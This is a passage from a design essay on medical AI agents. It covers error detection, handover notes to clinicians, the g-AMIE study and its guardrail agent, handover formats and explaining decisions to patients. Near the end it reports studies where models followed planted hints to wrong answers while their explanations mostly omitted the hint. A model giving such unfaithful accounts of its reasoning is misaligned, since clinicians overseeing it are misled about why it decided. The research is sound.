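An agent that decides for itself when to defer has to detect its own mistakes. The Boston analysis is good evidence against letting agents make this decision, but GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.819 is evidence against ruling this out entirely, since a model that could not distinguish its errors from its correct answers would score 0.5.

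People also have trouble judging when they are wrong. Brodeur and colleagues cite research in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. One experiment in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* used general factual questions, and both people and language models were close to chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Medicine supplements doctors' self-knowledge by limiting what each profession may do and requiring certain tests before certain treatments. A service can set similar limits for an agent.

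Software outside the model can do much of the recognising for two of the four limits. A checklist can show that nobody has asked about blood thinners, however confident the model is, and a list of permitted tasks can block a change of dose. Suppose 100 patients each leave out a crucial fact. A model that detects 56% of these gaps, the rate GPT-5.5 achieved with unanswerable questions, misses 44. If a checklist catches 80% of those, about 9 remain. The real number would be higher if the model and the checklist tend to miss the same unusual facts.

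Uncertain answers are harder to catch from outside. Sampling and verifiers help, but they miss errors that models share. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes an agent that samples several differential diagnoses and sends the case for further review when they disagree too much. This check would miss a mistake that the agent repeated confidently across samples.

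Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to recognise as beyond the agent, because nobody can list in advance everything it hasn't seen. The agent's confidence is also least reliable in these cases. In *Predictive metacognition*, a study outside medicine, every model's calibration got worse on an unfamiliar set of questions, even though the models answered more of them correctly. Special training reduced the decline but did not remove it. The software can compare a new patient's age, language, illnesses and medicines with those in the test cases and stop the agent if it finds too few similar patients. This check can flag a patient whose record shows a heart transplant, but not one with a rare disease that begins like flu.

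A narrow scope makes this problem smaller. A service that only renews one blood-pressure medicine for adults can test its agent on most of the situations it will meet, which isn't possible for a service that accepts any complaint. The objection is therefore strong against an agent that takes any case and relies on its own confidence to decide when to stop, but much weaker against one with a short list of tasks, fixed checks and a clinician within reach.

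### The four limits in the case of the 58-year-old

The emergency rule has already triggered the ambulance call, so these checks must not delay or cancel it. The agent uses them to decide what to do while the patient waits.

| What comes up | Limit | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't know whether the patient takes blood thinners | Missing information | Asks, and records "unknown" if no answer comes |
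| There is no ECG | Missing information that no question can supply | Records "not done" and stops trying to settle the diagnosis |
| Reflux still looks likelier than a heart attack | Uncertain answer with a dangerous alternative | Leaves the diagnosis to the clinician and gives no reassurance |
| The record shows a heart transplant | Unfamiliar case | Stops interpreting symptoms, tells the clinician why, and passes on what the patient reports |
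| The patient asks whether to skip tonight's insulin | Task outside scope | Declines to advise and puts the question to the clinician at once |

If the clinician doesn't answer, the agent calls the next clinician on the list and passes the insulin question to the emergency call handler. It keeps the chat open and tells the patient that the ambulance is still on its way and that no clinician has joined yet. It doesn't give cautious advice of its own, as it might when a patient with a mild stomach ache faces a long wait.

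## What passes to the clinician at handover

The doctor who takes over the 58-year-old's case shortly before midnight has never met the patient and may be looking after many others. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes the start of a hospital night shift as particularly risky because the doctor on duty has more patients, knows few of them, and gets less supervision from senior colleagues. But the outgoing doctor in a hospital has usually examined the patients, while a remote clinician takes over from software that has examined very little. The remote clinician may also have only a minute or two to decide what to do.

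### What the note has to contain

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how three commercial products pass customer service conversations from AI agents to humans. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant data, Intercom's Fin can add a summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole exchange in one email thread. The paper gives no evidence that any of these products checks whether the person taking over has understood the case.

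A clinician should always be able to open the full transcript, but can't search thirty messages for a mention of an aching jaw while the patient waits, so the agent has to write a short note that starts with the reason for the handover. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a minimum for agents of any kind: what the agent has done and tried, which condition triggered the escalation, and what the human could do next, labelled as a suggestion. *Train the Trainers* (2026), a design for mental-health support among soldiers, also includes local constraints in the handover. For the 58-year-old, the main constraint is that the hospital is two hours away.

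Each finding passed to the clinician needs its source. StrokeGuard, the stroke-testing system that Yang and colleagues built, copies each stored result and its source into a fixed report template without a language model reinterpreting them. When a language model does write the summary, it can at least flag statements with little support in the record. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that does this and rewrites only those statements.

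The note also has to show what is still unknown. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for agents that talk to patients, gives its top score only to agents that treat an empty field in the record as possibly incomplete. If the allergy field is blank, the agent should ask about allergies rather than assume there are none.

The clinician also needs to know what the patient has already heard, which may be less than the agent generated. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) studies patients who interrupt Dora, a voice agent that answers questions after cataract surgery, and scores only the words that reached the patient. If a patient interrupts before the agent says "do not drive yourself", the handover note must not list that warning as given.

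At 23:50, the note for the 58-year-old might look like this:

| Part of the note | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for handover | Emergency rule applied at 23:38: diabetes with indigestion, nausea and sweating |
| Urgency | Emergency. Ambulance service accepted the call at 23:40 and expects to arrive at about 00:20. Hospital is two hours away |
| Decisions needed now | Should the patient take aspirin while waiting? Should the patient take tonight's insulin? |
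| Findings | Indigestion, nausea, sweating (patient, 23:38). Speaks in full sentences (heard on the call, 23:42). Blood glucose 9.1 mmol/L (patient's own meter, 23:45). New ache in the jaw (patient, 23:47) |
| Not known | Blood thinners: asked twice, no answer. Allergies: field in the record is blank, patient has not confirmed |
| Not examined | Blood pressure, heart and lung sounds, abdomen, ECG |
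| Working diagnosis | Possible heart attack. Acid reflux also fits, and no test available at home can rule out a heart attack |
| What the patient has heard | Ambulance is coming; sit down; do not drive (opened 23:41). No diagnosis, and no advice on aspirin or insulin |
| Contact | Phone number and address confirmed. Patient is alone, front door unlocked |
| In charge | Agent, until a clinician accepts |

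The first three rows should be enough for the clinician to join the conversation. The unknowns listed further down directly affect the first decision. Aspirin is a common early treatment for a suspected heart attack, but it can harm a patient who is allergic to it or already takes blood thinners, so leaving out these two unknowns would make the note more dangerous, even if it looked tidier.

### SOAP, SBAR and I-PASS

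Clinicians already have standard formats for passing on a case, and each covers part of what an agent's note needs. The SOAP note, which the physician Lawrence Weed devised, records what the patient reports (*subjective*), what someone has observed or measured (*objective*), the diagnosis or differential (*assessment*), and what should happen next (*plan*). It works well as a lasting record but has no obvious place for the reason for the handover or for what the patient already knows.

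SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, and suits a short phone call. For the 58-year-old, the situation is a possible heart attack with an ambulance on the way. The background is diabetes and a hospital two hours away, the assessment is that nobody can rule out a heart attack at home, and the recommendation is for the clinician to join now and decide about aspirin and insulin. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) states that SBAR has become the dominant format of its kind and cites evidence that routine use improves patient safety.

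I-PASS is the handover format with the best-known trial. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the person taking over repeats the main points back so that the person handing over can correct any mistakes.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, introduced I-PASS among trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The trainees attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. The researchers compared the six months before the change with the six months after, covering 10,740 admissions.

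| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 100 admissions | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm per 100 admissions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm per 100 admissions | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Minutes per patient for a spoken handover | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handovers took about as long as before. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handovers caused the improvement. But the study had no concurrent control group, and the nurses who searched for errors knew which period they were in, though the doctors who classified the errors did not. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while medication errors showed no significant change, so a good handover format may do little to prevent a mistake with the 58-year-old's insulin.

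Later studies confirm that I-PASS improves written handovers, but they give less clear evidence that it benefits patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers and found improvement in eight of nine elements after 18 months, but no significant change in readmissions or several complications. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, found improvement in every element.

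People tend to stop using the I-PASS format after a while. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies this as the format's main limitation and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. Software that writes the note can fill in every heading every time, so this problem should largely disappear. But the software can't do the last step, in which the clinician repeats the case back. Starmer and colleagues introduced the format, the training and the feedback together, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from that step. An agent that sends a complete I-PASS note but gets no reply from the clinician may be leaving out the most important part.

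### How g-AMIE prepares a case for a doctor

In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues at Google presented g-AMIE, short for guardrailed AMIE, an agent that interviews patients by text chat to prepare a handover to a doctor. It may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a test, a medicine or a referral. The doctor reviews the case afterwards and decides what to tell the patient.

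The interview has three phases:

1. **Intake.** The agent takes a general history and updates a summary before each reply. It moves on when it knows enough for a first differential diagnosis, or when it reaches a limit on the number of turns.
2. **Testing the differential.** The agent asks questions that separate the candidate diagnoses and revises the list after each answer. It stops when its confidence is high or it reaches another limit.
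3. **Conclusion.** The agent summarises what it has heard, asks the patient to correct or add to it, invites questions, and explains that a doctor will receive the transcript.

High confidence is a weak reason to end the second phase, because in the later Boston study AMIE's confidence rose whether or not its first diagnosis was right. Inviting corrections to the summary partly makes up for this, since it can bring out a fact the agent never asked about.

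The instruction not to give advice can fail when a worried patient presses for an answer. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice, up to three times. To test this safeguard, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed on 80% of the turns, so even people find it hard to separate information from advice. The guardrail's model matched the final labels about 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed most, which made the test easier. At about 13 turns per conversation, a 4% error rate means roughly one wrong judgement in every two conversations, either letting advice through or blocking a harmless message.

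After the interview, a third agent writes the SOAP note. It first extracts the subjective and objective parts from the transcript into a fixed structure, entering "N/A" where the transcript has no information. It then works out the assessment and plan from the transcript and those two parts. Finally, it drafts a plain-language message to the patient. This order keeps the facts separate from the reasoning, but "N/A" is too vague for a handover because it covers both questions that were never asked and questions the patient could not answer.

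The doctor reviews all this in a web page that Google calls the clinician cockpit. Ten outpatient doctors helped to design it, each in a one-hour video session. They first described how they take over patients and then had twenty minutes to sketch an ideal screen. All of them wanted a SOAP note, access to the full conversation, and the ability to edit. The finished cockpit shows the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. (In the Boston study of AMIE, clinicians likewise had a transcript and a summary before the appointment, as Google Research describes, though a summary helps only those who read it.)

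Neither button calls an ambulance, and one of the paper's examples shows why that matters. An actor playing a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain hears the summary, then adds that last week's vomit looked like coffee grounds. This can be a sign of stomach bleeding and usually needs urgent hospital assessment. g-AMIE says that it could be significant, adds it to the record, and then explains that it can't recommend tests and that instructions will follow by email.

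Withholding "go to hospital now" was correct under g-AMIE's rules, because that instruction is individual advice. A real service would have to exempt emergency instructions from the guardrail against unauthorised advice, or patients would not receive urgent warnings.

### g-AMIE against clinicians under the same rules

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE in an OSCE with 60 scenarios. Actors did each scenario three times by text chat: once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. In the United States, the last two professions diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice, and they wrote their own SOAP notes and draft messages. Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases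 in the cockpit without knowing who had done the interview. Independent doctors then rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Red flags covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
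| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

Vedadi and colleagues give two red-flag figures for human clinicians but do not say which group each belongs to. They also report that nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at drawing out key information, so the lower figure is probably the doctors'. A language model judged whether the diagnoses were correct.

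The results for withholding advice depend on what counts as advice. One rater judged each conversation. By these ratings, g-AMIE definitely gave advice in none of its conversations, compared with 15% for the doctors and 5% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One borderline case was g-AMIE's suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings. A doctor clearly violated the restriction by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy that the dose of a medicine needed adjusting, before any reviewer had seen the case.

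g-AMIE's notes scored higher than the humans' for readability, completeness and accuracy, except in the objective part. It often left that part empty even though the actors could report a temperature or a pulse. Its errors could also affect the diagnosis. In one case, it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then listed gallbladder inflammation as less likely.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times come from an earlier study with different doctors. Reviewers rejected g-AMIE's message in 6.7% of cases. If each of those patients needs a full consultation, the time saved falls to about a third. Within the g-AMIE study, g-AMIE's notes took slightly more time to review than the humans' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were much longer.

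### Why the comparison probably underrates the clinicians

The human groups had to work in a way that suits software. Doctors learn to connect their questions to possible diagnoses and to discuss those with the patient, but the study required them to leave out the discussion without training them to do so. They also had to type the whole conversation and then write a SOAP note and a message by hand, while g-AMIE could produce a long note with almost no effort. None of the clinicians had the software that many doctors now use to help with writing. Stutz and Harris, two of the study's researchers, write in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (2025) that the design would probably underestimate clinicians' abilities significantly.

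The red-flag figures need similar care. Each scenario came with ten red-flag symptoms, but a good clinician would not be expected to ask about those that earlier answers had made irrelevant. An agent can ask about all ten regardless, and it gains points for doing so. The gap between the two human groups is also hard to interpret, because the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more experience (medians of eight and six years, against 4.5 for the doctors) and may have had more practice with this sort of interview.

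These objections weaken the claim that g-AMIE is a better clinician. They matter less for handover, where a service needs to know whether a doctor can work from the agent's notes. The evidence that a doctor can is fairly good, at least with actors, as raters considered g-AMIE's record sufficient for further care in 80% of cases. A doctor working in the usual way might still have done better than anyone in the study.

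### Edits that did not improve the diagnosis

The reviewing doctors often edited g-AMIE's notes but rarely improved the diagnosis. Their edits improved diagnostic quality in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits improved it in 12 scenarios when other doctors had written the notes, and in 10 when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had.

Part of this pattern could be statistical, because a very good note has more room to get worse and a poor one has more room to improve, whatever the reviewer does. Some reviewers were also shortening the note or making it suitable for billing, so the independent raters may have disagreed with them about what a note is for. Reviewers consistently corrected invented details, but independent raters thought the message to the patient needed different editing in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

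In interviews afterwards, seven of the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding. They wanted bullet points instead of g-AMIE's long paragraphs, and a line stating the clinical setting, such as an emergency department or primary care. They also wanted more than two buttons, including ways to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. A doctor who wanted to ask the patient one more question could only send the message or request another consultation, so the limited options may have contributed to some of the poor decisions.

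### Live transfer, queued review and emergency referral

g-AMIE's cases wait in a queue, which suits a week-old stomach ache but would be dangerous for the 58-year-old. An agent needs three kinds of handover. In a live transfer, a clinician joins while the patient is still in the conversation. In a queued review, a clinician decides later. In an emergency referral, the agent brings in the ambulance service, usually with a live transfer to the overseeing clinician at the same time.

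The software should store the name of whoever is in charge and change it only when the next person accepts the handover. Until then, the agent remains responsible for monitoring the patient, even if it has no authority to treat.

| | Live transfer | Queued review | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| In charge before acceptance | Agent, within its permissions | Agent, which may ask questions and raise the urgency but not advise on treatment | Agent, which gives only instructions that clinicians wrote in advance |
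| What counts as acceptance | Clinician presses "accept" and repeats the problem and the first action | A named doctor claims the case; arrival in the queue does not count | Call handler repeats the address and problem and gives a reference number |
| In charge afterwards | Clinician | That doctor, until the patient has the decision | Call handler for the ambulance; overseeing clinician for questions such as insulin; ambulance crew on arrival |
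| Connection drops | Clinician keeps the case and phones the patient; agent keeps the chat open | Patient resumes at the same question; an unopened decision goes out again by phone | Ambulance keeps coming; agent and clinician both try to reach the patient |
| Nobody answers | After one minute, agent calls the next clinician on the list, then the emergency service if delay is unsafe | At the deadline, case moves to another doctor and patient gets a new time | Agent redials, asks the patient to call too, and alerts the clinician |

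*SCOPE* (2026), which deals with rules for customer-service agents, gives a test for whether a reply has connected someone with a human. A live transfer passes, as does a promise that a human will call, but a phone number for the customer to ring does not. Medicine needs a stricter test, in which a promised call or an open ticket doesn't count as a handover until a named person accepts it, because a patient who hears "a doctor will contact you" may stop looking for help.

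If the connection fails during a handover, the system should keep the results of completed steps so that a clinician who reconnects doesn't have to ask the 58-year-old everything again. In the study of Google's AI co-clinician by Shah and colleagues, technical difficulties forced the researchers to repeat 4 of 120 video encounters, about 3%. A patient with a possible heart attack may not be able to start again. StrokeGuard handles failed recordings in the way a handover should, since a failure affects only its own step and the system keeps the results of the finished ones.

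A connection that fails during acceptance is harder to handle. If the signal drops after the clinician presses "accept" but before the software receives the acceptance, the clinician may think the case is theirs while the agent is still looking for a clinician. The clinician's screen should therefore show the case as accepted only after the software has confirmed it, and the agent should keep watching the patient until then. Both may be looking after the patient for a few seconds, which is much safer than having no one do so. If a second clinician has accepted in the meantime, the software keeps the first acceptance it received and tells the other clinician who has the case.

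The agent must also be able to change the kind of handover. When the 47-year-old patient played by the actor mentioned the vomit, the agent should have moved from a queued review to an emergency referral without waiting for a doctor to open the case.

### When each side thinks the other is acting

Suppose a clinician has accepted the 58-year-old's case and is on the phone to the ambulance service. The patient types the question about insulin again. The agent does not answer because it is no longer in charge. The clinician does not see the message, or assumes the agent is dealing with the chat. The patient gets no reply, even though the agent and the clinician are both following the rules.

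A single name at the top of the case isn't enough to prevent this, because one case contains several tasks. Each open task needs its own owner and a time by which it must be done:

| Task at 23:53 | Owner | If not done |
|---|---|---|
| Decide about aspirin and insulin | Clinician | Agent alerts the clinician after one minute, then calls a second one |
| Watch the chat for new symptoms | Agent | Software alerts the clinician if the agent stops responding |
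| Keep the ambulance on its way | Call handler | Clinician calls the ambulance service at 00:20 |
| Tell the patient who is in charge | Agent | Clinician's screen shows that the patient has not seen it |

The patient should also see this in simple words, such as "Dr Lee is now looking after you, and I will pass on your messages". A patient who knows that nobody has joined yet can phone a neighbour or call the emergency number again.

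Another layer of software can make the confusion worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a system for managing blood glucose that escalates whenever its confidence in a recommendation falls below 0.7. It passes on the recommendation, the safety concern, the confidence score and a more cautious alternative. This message is useful, but it goes first to a second agent acting for the caregiver, which decides whether to involve a clinician. Until it does, no clinician has the case, and a log entry of "escalated" would be misleading.

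### Returning the case to the agent

When a clinician hands a case back to the agent, the handover needs as much care as one to a human. Three days later, the 58-year-old leaves hospital after treatment for a heart attack, with new medicines and a different insulin dose. The hospital doctor wants the agent to check in with the patient every day for a month.

The return note must state the confirmed diagnosis, what has changed, what the agent should ask, and which answers it should escalate to a clinician. It also needs contingency plans, as I-PASS does, such as who phones if the patient hasn't replied by 10 a.m. and who covers for that person at the weekend. The note needs an end date too, because otherwise the agent may keep asking about chest pain after everyone has stopped reading the answers.

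The agent should then repeat the plan back before taking the case, as a human receiver should under I-PASS. The software checks each task against the list of what the agent may do. If the doctor has asked the agent to adjust the insulin dose and it isn't authorized to, it declines that task, and the doctor remains responsible for the task until another clinician accepts it. The software must also mark the old working diagnosis and insulin dose as out of date. Otherwise, the agent could ask about reflux or remind the patient to take the wrong dose.

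A clinician may also return a case to the agent less formally, within minutes. The clinician who joined at 23:52 may answer the question about aspirin, leave for another emergency, and expect the agent to look after the patient until the ambulance arrives. If the clinician closes the window without handing the case back, the software should keep the case in the clinician's name, have the agent continue watching the chat, and phone the clinician.

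## Explaining decisions to the patient and to the clinician

When an agent calls an ambulance, the patient and the clinician both need to know why, but they use the explanation differently. The patient must decide whether to sit still and wait for it, and must notice if their condition gets worse. The clinician has a minute or two to find out whether the agent has made a mistake. "Ischaemia cannot be excluded" helps the clinician but means nothing to most patients. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) separates explanations for regular users from explanations for experts, because how well people understand an explanation depends on what they already know.

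### Telling patients that they are talking to software

Brown and Yamoah describe services in which nobody makes sure that patients know software is involved. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients in Tanzanian tuberculosis screening receive a result without hearing that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong. They also have no formal way to ask a clinician to check it. The same gaps exist in Zambia, where software screens for eye disease caused by diabetes. In Ghana, a patient who describes symptoms to a chatbot by phone may be unable to tell from the screen that software is making the assessment. (A nurse may still explain this in person at some clinics.)

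Brown and Yamoah propose plain-language consent that mentions the agent, and a right to human review. In a chat, the agent can make the disclosure in a sentence or two: "I am a computer program. A doctor can read this chat and take over." It should say this in the first message, before the patient writes anything private. It should repeat the disclosure after a handover, because a patient who has just read that Dr Lee is in charge may assume that Dr Lee writes every later message.

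Consent requires more than disclosure, because the patient must be able to refuse. For a routine complaint, the agent should explain what it may decide alone, who will see the answers and how to reach a human instead, then wait for the patient to agree. If reaching a human takes three weeks longer, the patient has little choice. In an emergency, a consent screen must not delay the call for help. Once the ambulance is on its way, the agent can ask for consent to use the camera or store a recording.

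### Whether patients can tell good advice from bad

Disclosure does little to protect patients who accept the software's output without question. Many patients are cautious when asked about AI in general terms. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of about 13,500 people, 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis.

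People seem less cautious when they read actual answers. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers by accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

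In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found people somewhat better at spotting errors, though not in the most dangerous cases. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about five complaints. One of the three answers for each complaint was wrong.

| Wrong advice about | Judged inaccurate | Neutral | Judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
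| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% |

A confident or tentative tone made little difference to participants, who generally thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers as right or wrong themselves, without a clinician, and did not vary tone and disclaimers independently. Each complaint had only one wrong answer, so the wording of that answer may explain its result just as well as the complaint does.

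Participants in the Oxford experiment did little better than chance at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions, even though they had a whole conversation to draw on. Bean and colleagues found that 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots mentioned were correct, compared with 38.7% of those on participants' final lists.

In a small comparison reported in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 questions from an online health forum. The physicians clearly preferred some models to others, while the lay people rated all three favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand.

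A service therefore can't rely on patients to catch the agent's mistakes. Explanations to patients should mainly help them act correctly, and someone else has to check the diagnosis.

### What the patient needs to hear

Patients should know what may be wrong and how sure the agent is. Tentative wording probably won't convey doubt, given how Denecke and Gabarron's participants responded to it. A percentage can mislead too, because a 10% chance of a heart attack may reassure someone who would rather stay at home. The agent should state what it cannot determine and what the patient should do as a result.

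Safety-netting advice has to be specific. "See a doctor if it gets worse" leaves the patient to decide what counts as worse. Someone staying at home with a week-old stomach ache should be told to call an ambulance if they have black stools or vomit that looks like coffee grounds, and to book an appointment if the pain hasn't eased by Friday.

The agent then has to check that the patient has understood. Almost anyone will answer yes to "Do you understand?", so clinicians often ask patients to repeat the plan in their own words, a method called teach-back. An agent can compare the reply with a short list of points the patient must know. If one is missing, the agent explains that point again more simply, and if the patient still leaves it out, the agent brings in a human.

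At 23:51, the 58-year-old writes that an ambulance seems excessive for indigestion. Until now the agent has only given instructions. It replies with text that clinicians wrote in advance, adding the details of the case:

> I am a computer program, not a doctor. Indigestion with sweating and an aching jaw can be a sign of a heart attack, especially if you have diabetes. It may be something less serious, but nobody can tell without tests in hospital, so an ambulance is coming. It should reach you at about 00:20. Please stay seated and do not drive. If you feel faint, find it harder to breathe or get more pain, call the emergency number again straight away, then tell me. I have called a doctor, who has not joined yet. I will tell you when they join. Can you tell me what you will do if you start to feel worse?

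The message mentions the heart attack first because a patient who reads "probably your stomach" may not read on. It leaves out the other possible diagnoses and the percentages because they would not change what the patient should do. If the patient replies that they will drive to the hospital, the agent repeats the instruction and alerts the clinician.

### What patients and physicians expect from an agent

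In *Physicians' and Patients' Expectations From Digital Agents for Consultations*, Färber, Schwabe and colleagues (2024) derived design requirements from interviews with 25 patients and 22 physicians in Switzerland. They described three imaginary agents: one that silently advises the physician, one that speaks during the consultation, and one that helps the patient at home. All the patients accepted the silent agent, and most of them also liked the speaking one. About two-thirds of the physicians rejected the speaking agent because they feared for their credibility, their authority to decide and their patients' trust.

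Many patients had trouble with the explanations they already received. Eighteen of the 25 said medical information was complex, and ten could not remember everything their physician had told them. Twenty-one expected more transparency and control over their treatment.

Färber and colleagues arrived at nine requirements. During a consultation, the agent should make its role clear, support trust without damaging the physician's credibility, let the physician concentrate on the patient, and take over administrative work. Afterwards, it should tailor information to the patient, adapt its help with changing habits, monitor whether the patient follows the treatment and summarise this for the physician, and respond to the patient's questions. The ninth requirement is to connect the software used in the consultation with the patient's app.

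The interviews took place in 2019, and participants reacted to descriptions of agents they had never used. Färber and colleagues also acknowledge that the list is incomplete. The list does not require the agent to state how sure it is or to show its evidence, both of which matter more when no physician is in the room.

There should also be a limit to how far the agent protects the physician's credibility. Suppose the clinician wants to cancel the ambulance but has overlooked the aching jaw. The agent should immediately point out the symptom to the clinician, and the software should keep the ambulance coming until the clinician confirms having seen it. Arguing in front of the patient could do harm. Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues (2025), in *Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held three focus groups with 18 patients in Germany. One participant expected to be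 "completely lost" if an app and a doctor disagreed, and to lose trust in both. Whoever is in charge should therefore give the patient one current plan.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients often took agreement between an AI tool and their physician as independent confirmation. In a remote service, the clinician has usually read the agent's assessment before deciding, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent should tell the patient that the clinician has read its assessment, and should not present the clinician's view as a second opinion.

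Patients may also reject sound advice because it isn't what they wanted. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, several participants thought a consultation without a prescription had little value. When no medicine is needed, the agent should explain why waiting is the better treatment and when it will check on the patient again.

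### A convincing rationale may not be the real reason

Clinicians will tend to read the agent's reasons as an account of how it reached its answer. Rosenfeld and Richardson call an explanation faithful to the extent that its logic matches the system's own. A justification only gives reasons why the decision is right, which need not reflect how the system made it.

A language model can write a good justification for almost any diagnosis, because it has learned from medical texts how to write one. It has no separate record of its reasons to draw on. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can influence the answer, since the model processes its own text as it continues. But the answer may also depend on factors missing from that reasoning.

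Afolabi and colleagues used 100 medical exam questions to test whether the evidence that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 cite affects their answers. For each step of its reasoning, the model had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. The researchers then blanked out those words and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

They also report that removing a step improved answers at a higher rate than it harmed them, but the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT initially answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its improvement rate is based on only eight questions. Overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals.

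Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six other models and 150 questions. Each model named five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of all removals changed the answer, as did 19.2% of symptom removals. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%.

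Both tests probably make the explanations look less faithful than they are. When several findings support the same conclusion, removing one of them shouldn't change it. A good doctor would still send an ambulance to the 58-year-old if the message hadn't mentioned nausea, even though the nausea was part of the reason for sending it. Correct answers may also have more evidence behind them, which could explain why Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed them less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts.

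A second experiment by Afolabi and colleagues is more convincing because they knew what had changed the answer. They added a hint that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

A patient might mention that a brother had the same symptoms and it was only reflux. If this remark influences the software's assessment, the note might still leave it out and give only a late meal and the nausea as reasons for suspecting reflux. To test for this, the developer can have the software repeat the assessment without the remark and alert the clinician if the result changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current tests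 of clinical reasoning and argues for scoring it separately from correctness.

### Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if it helped clinicians recognise a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites textbooks, guidelines and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer.

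Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But they were much worse at rejecting CORA's mistakes when they thought a citation supported those mistakes.

| Situation | Physician found a supporting citation | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
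| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

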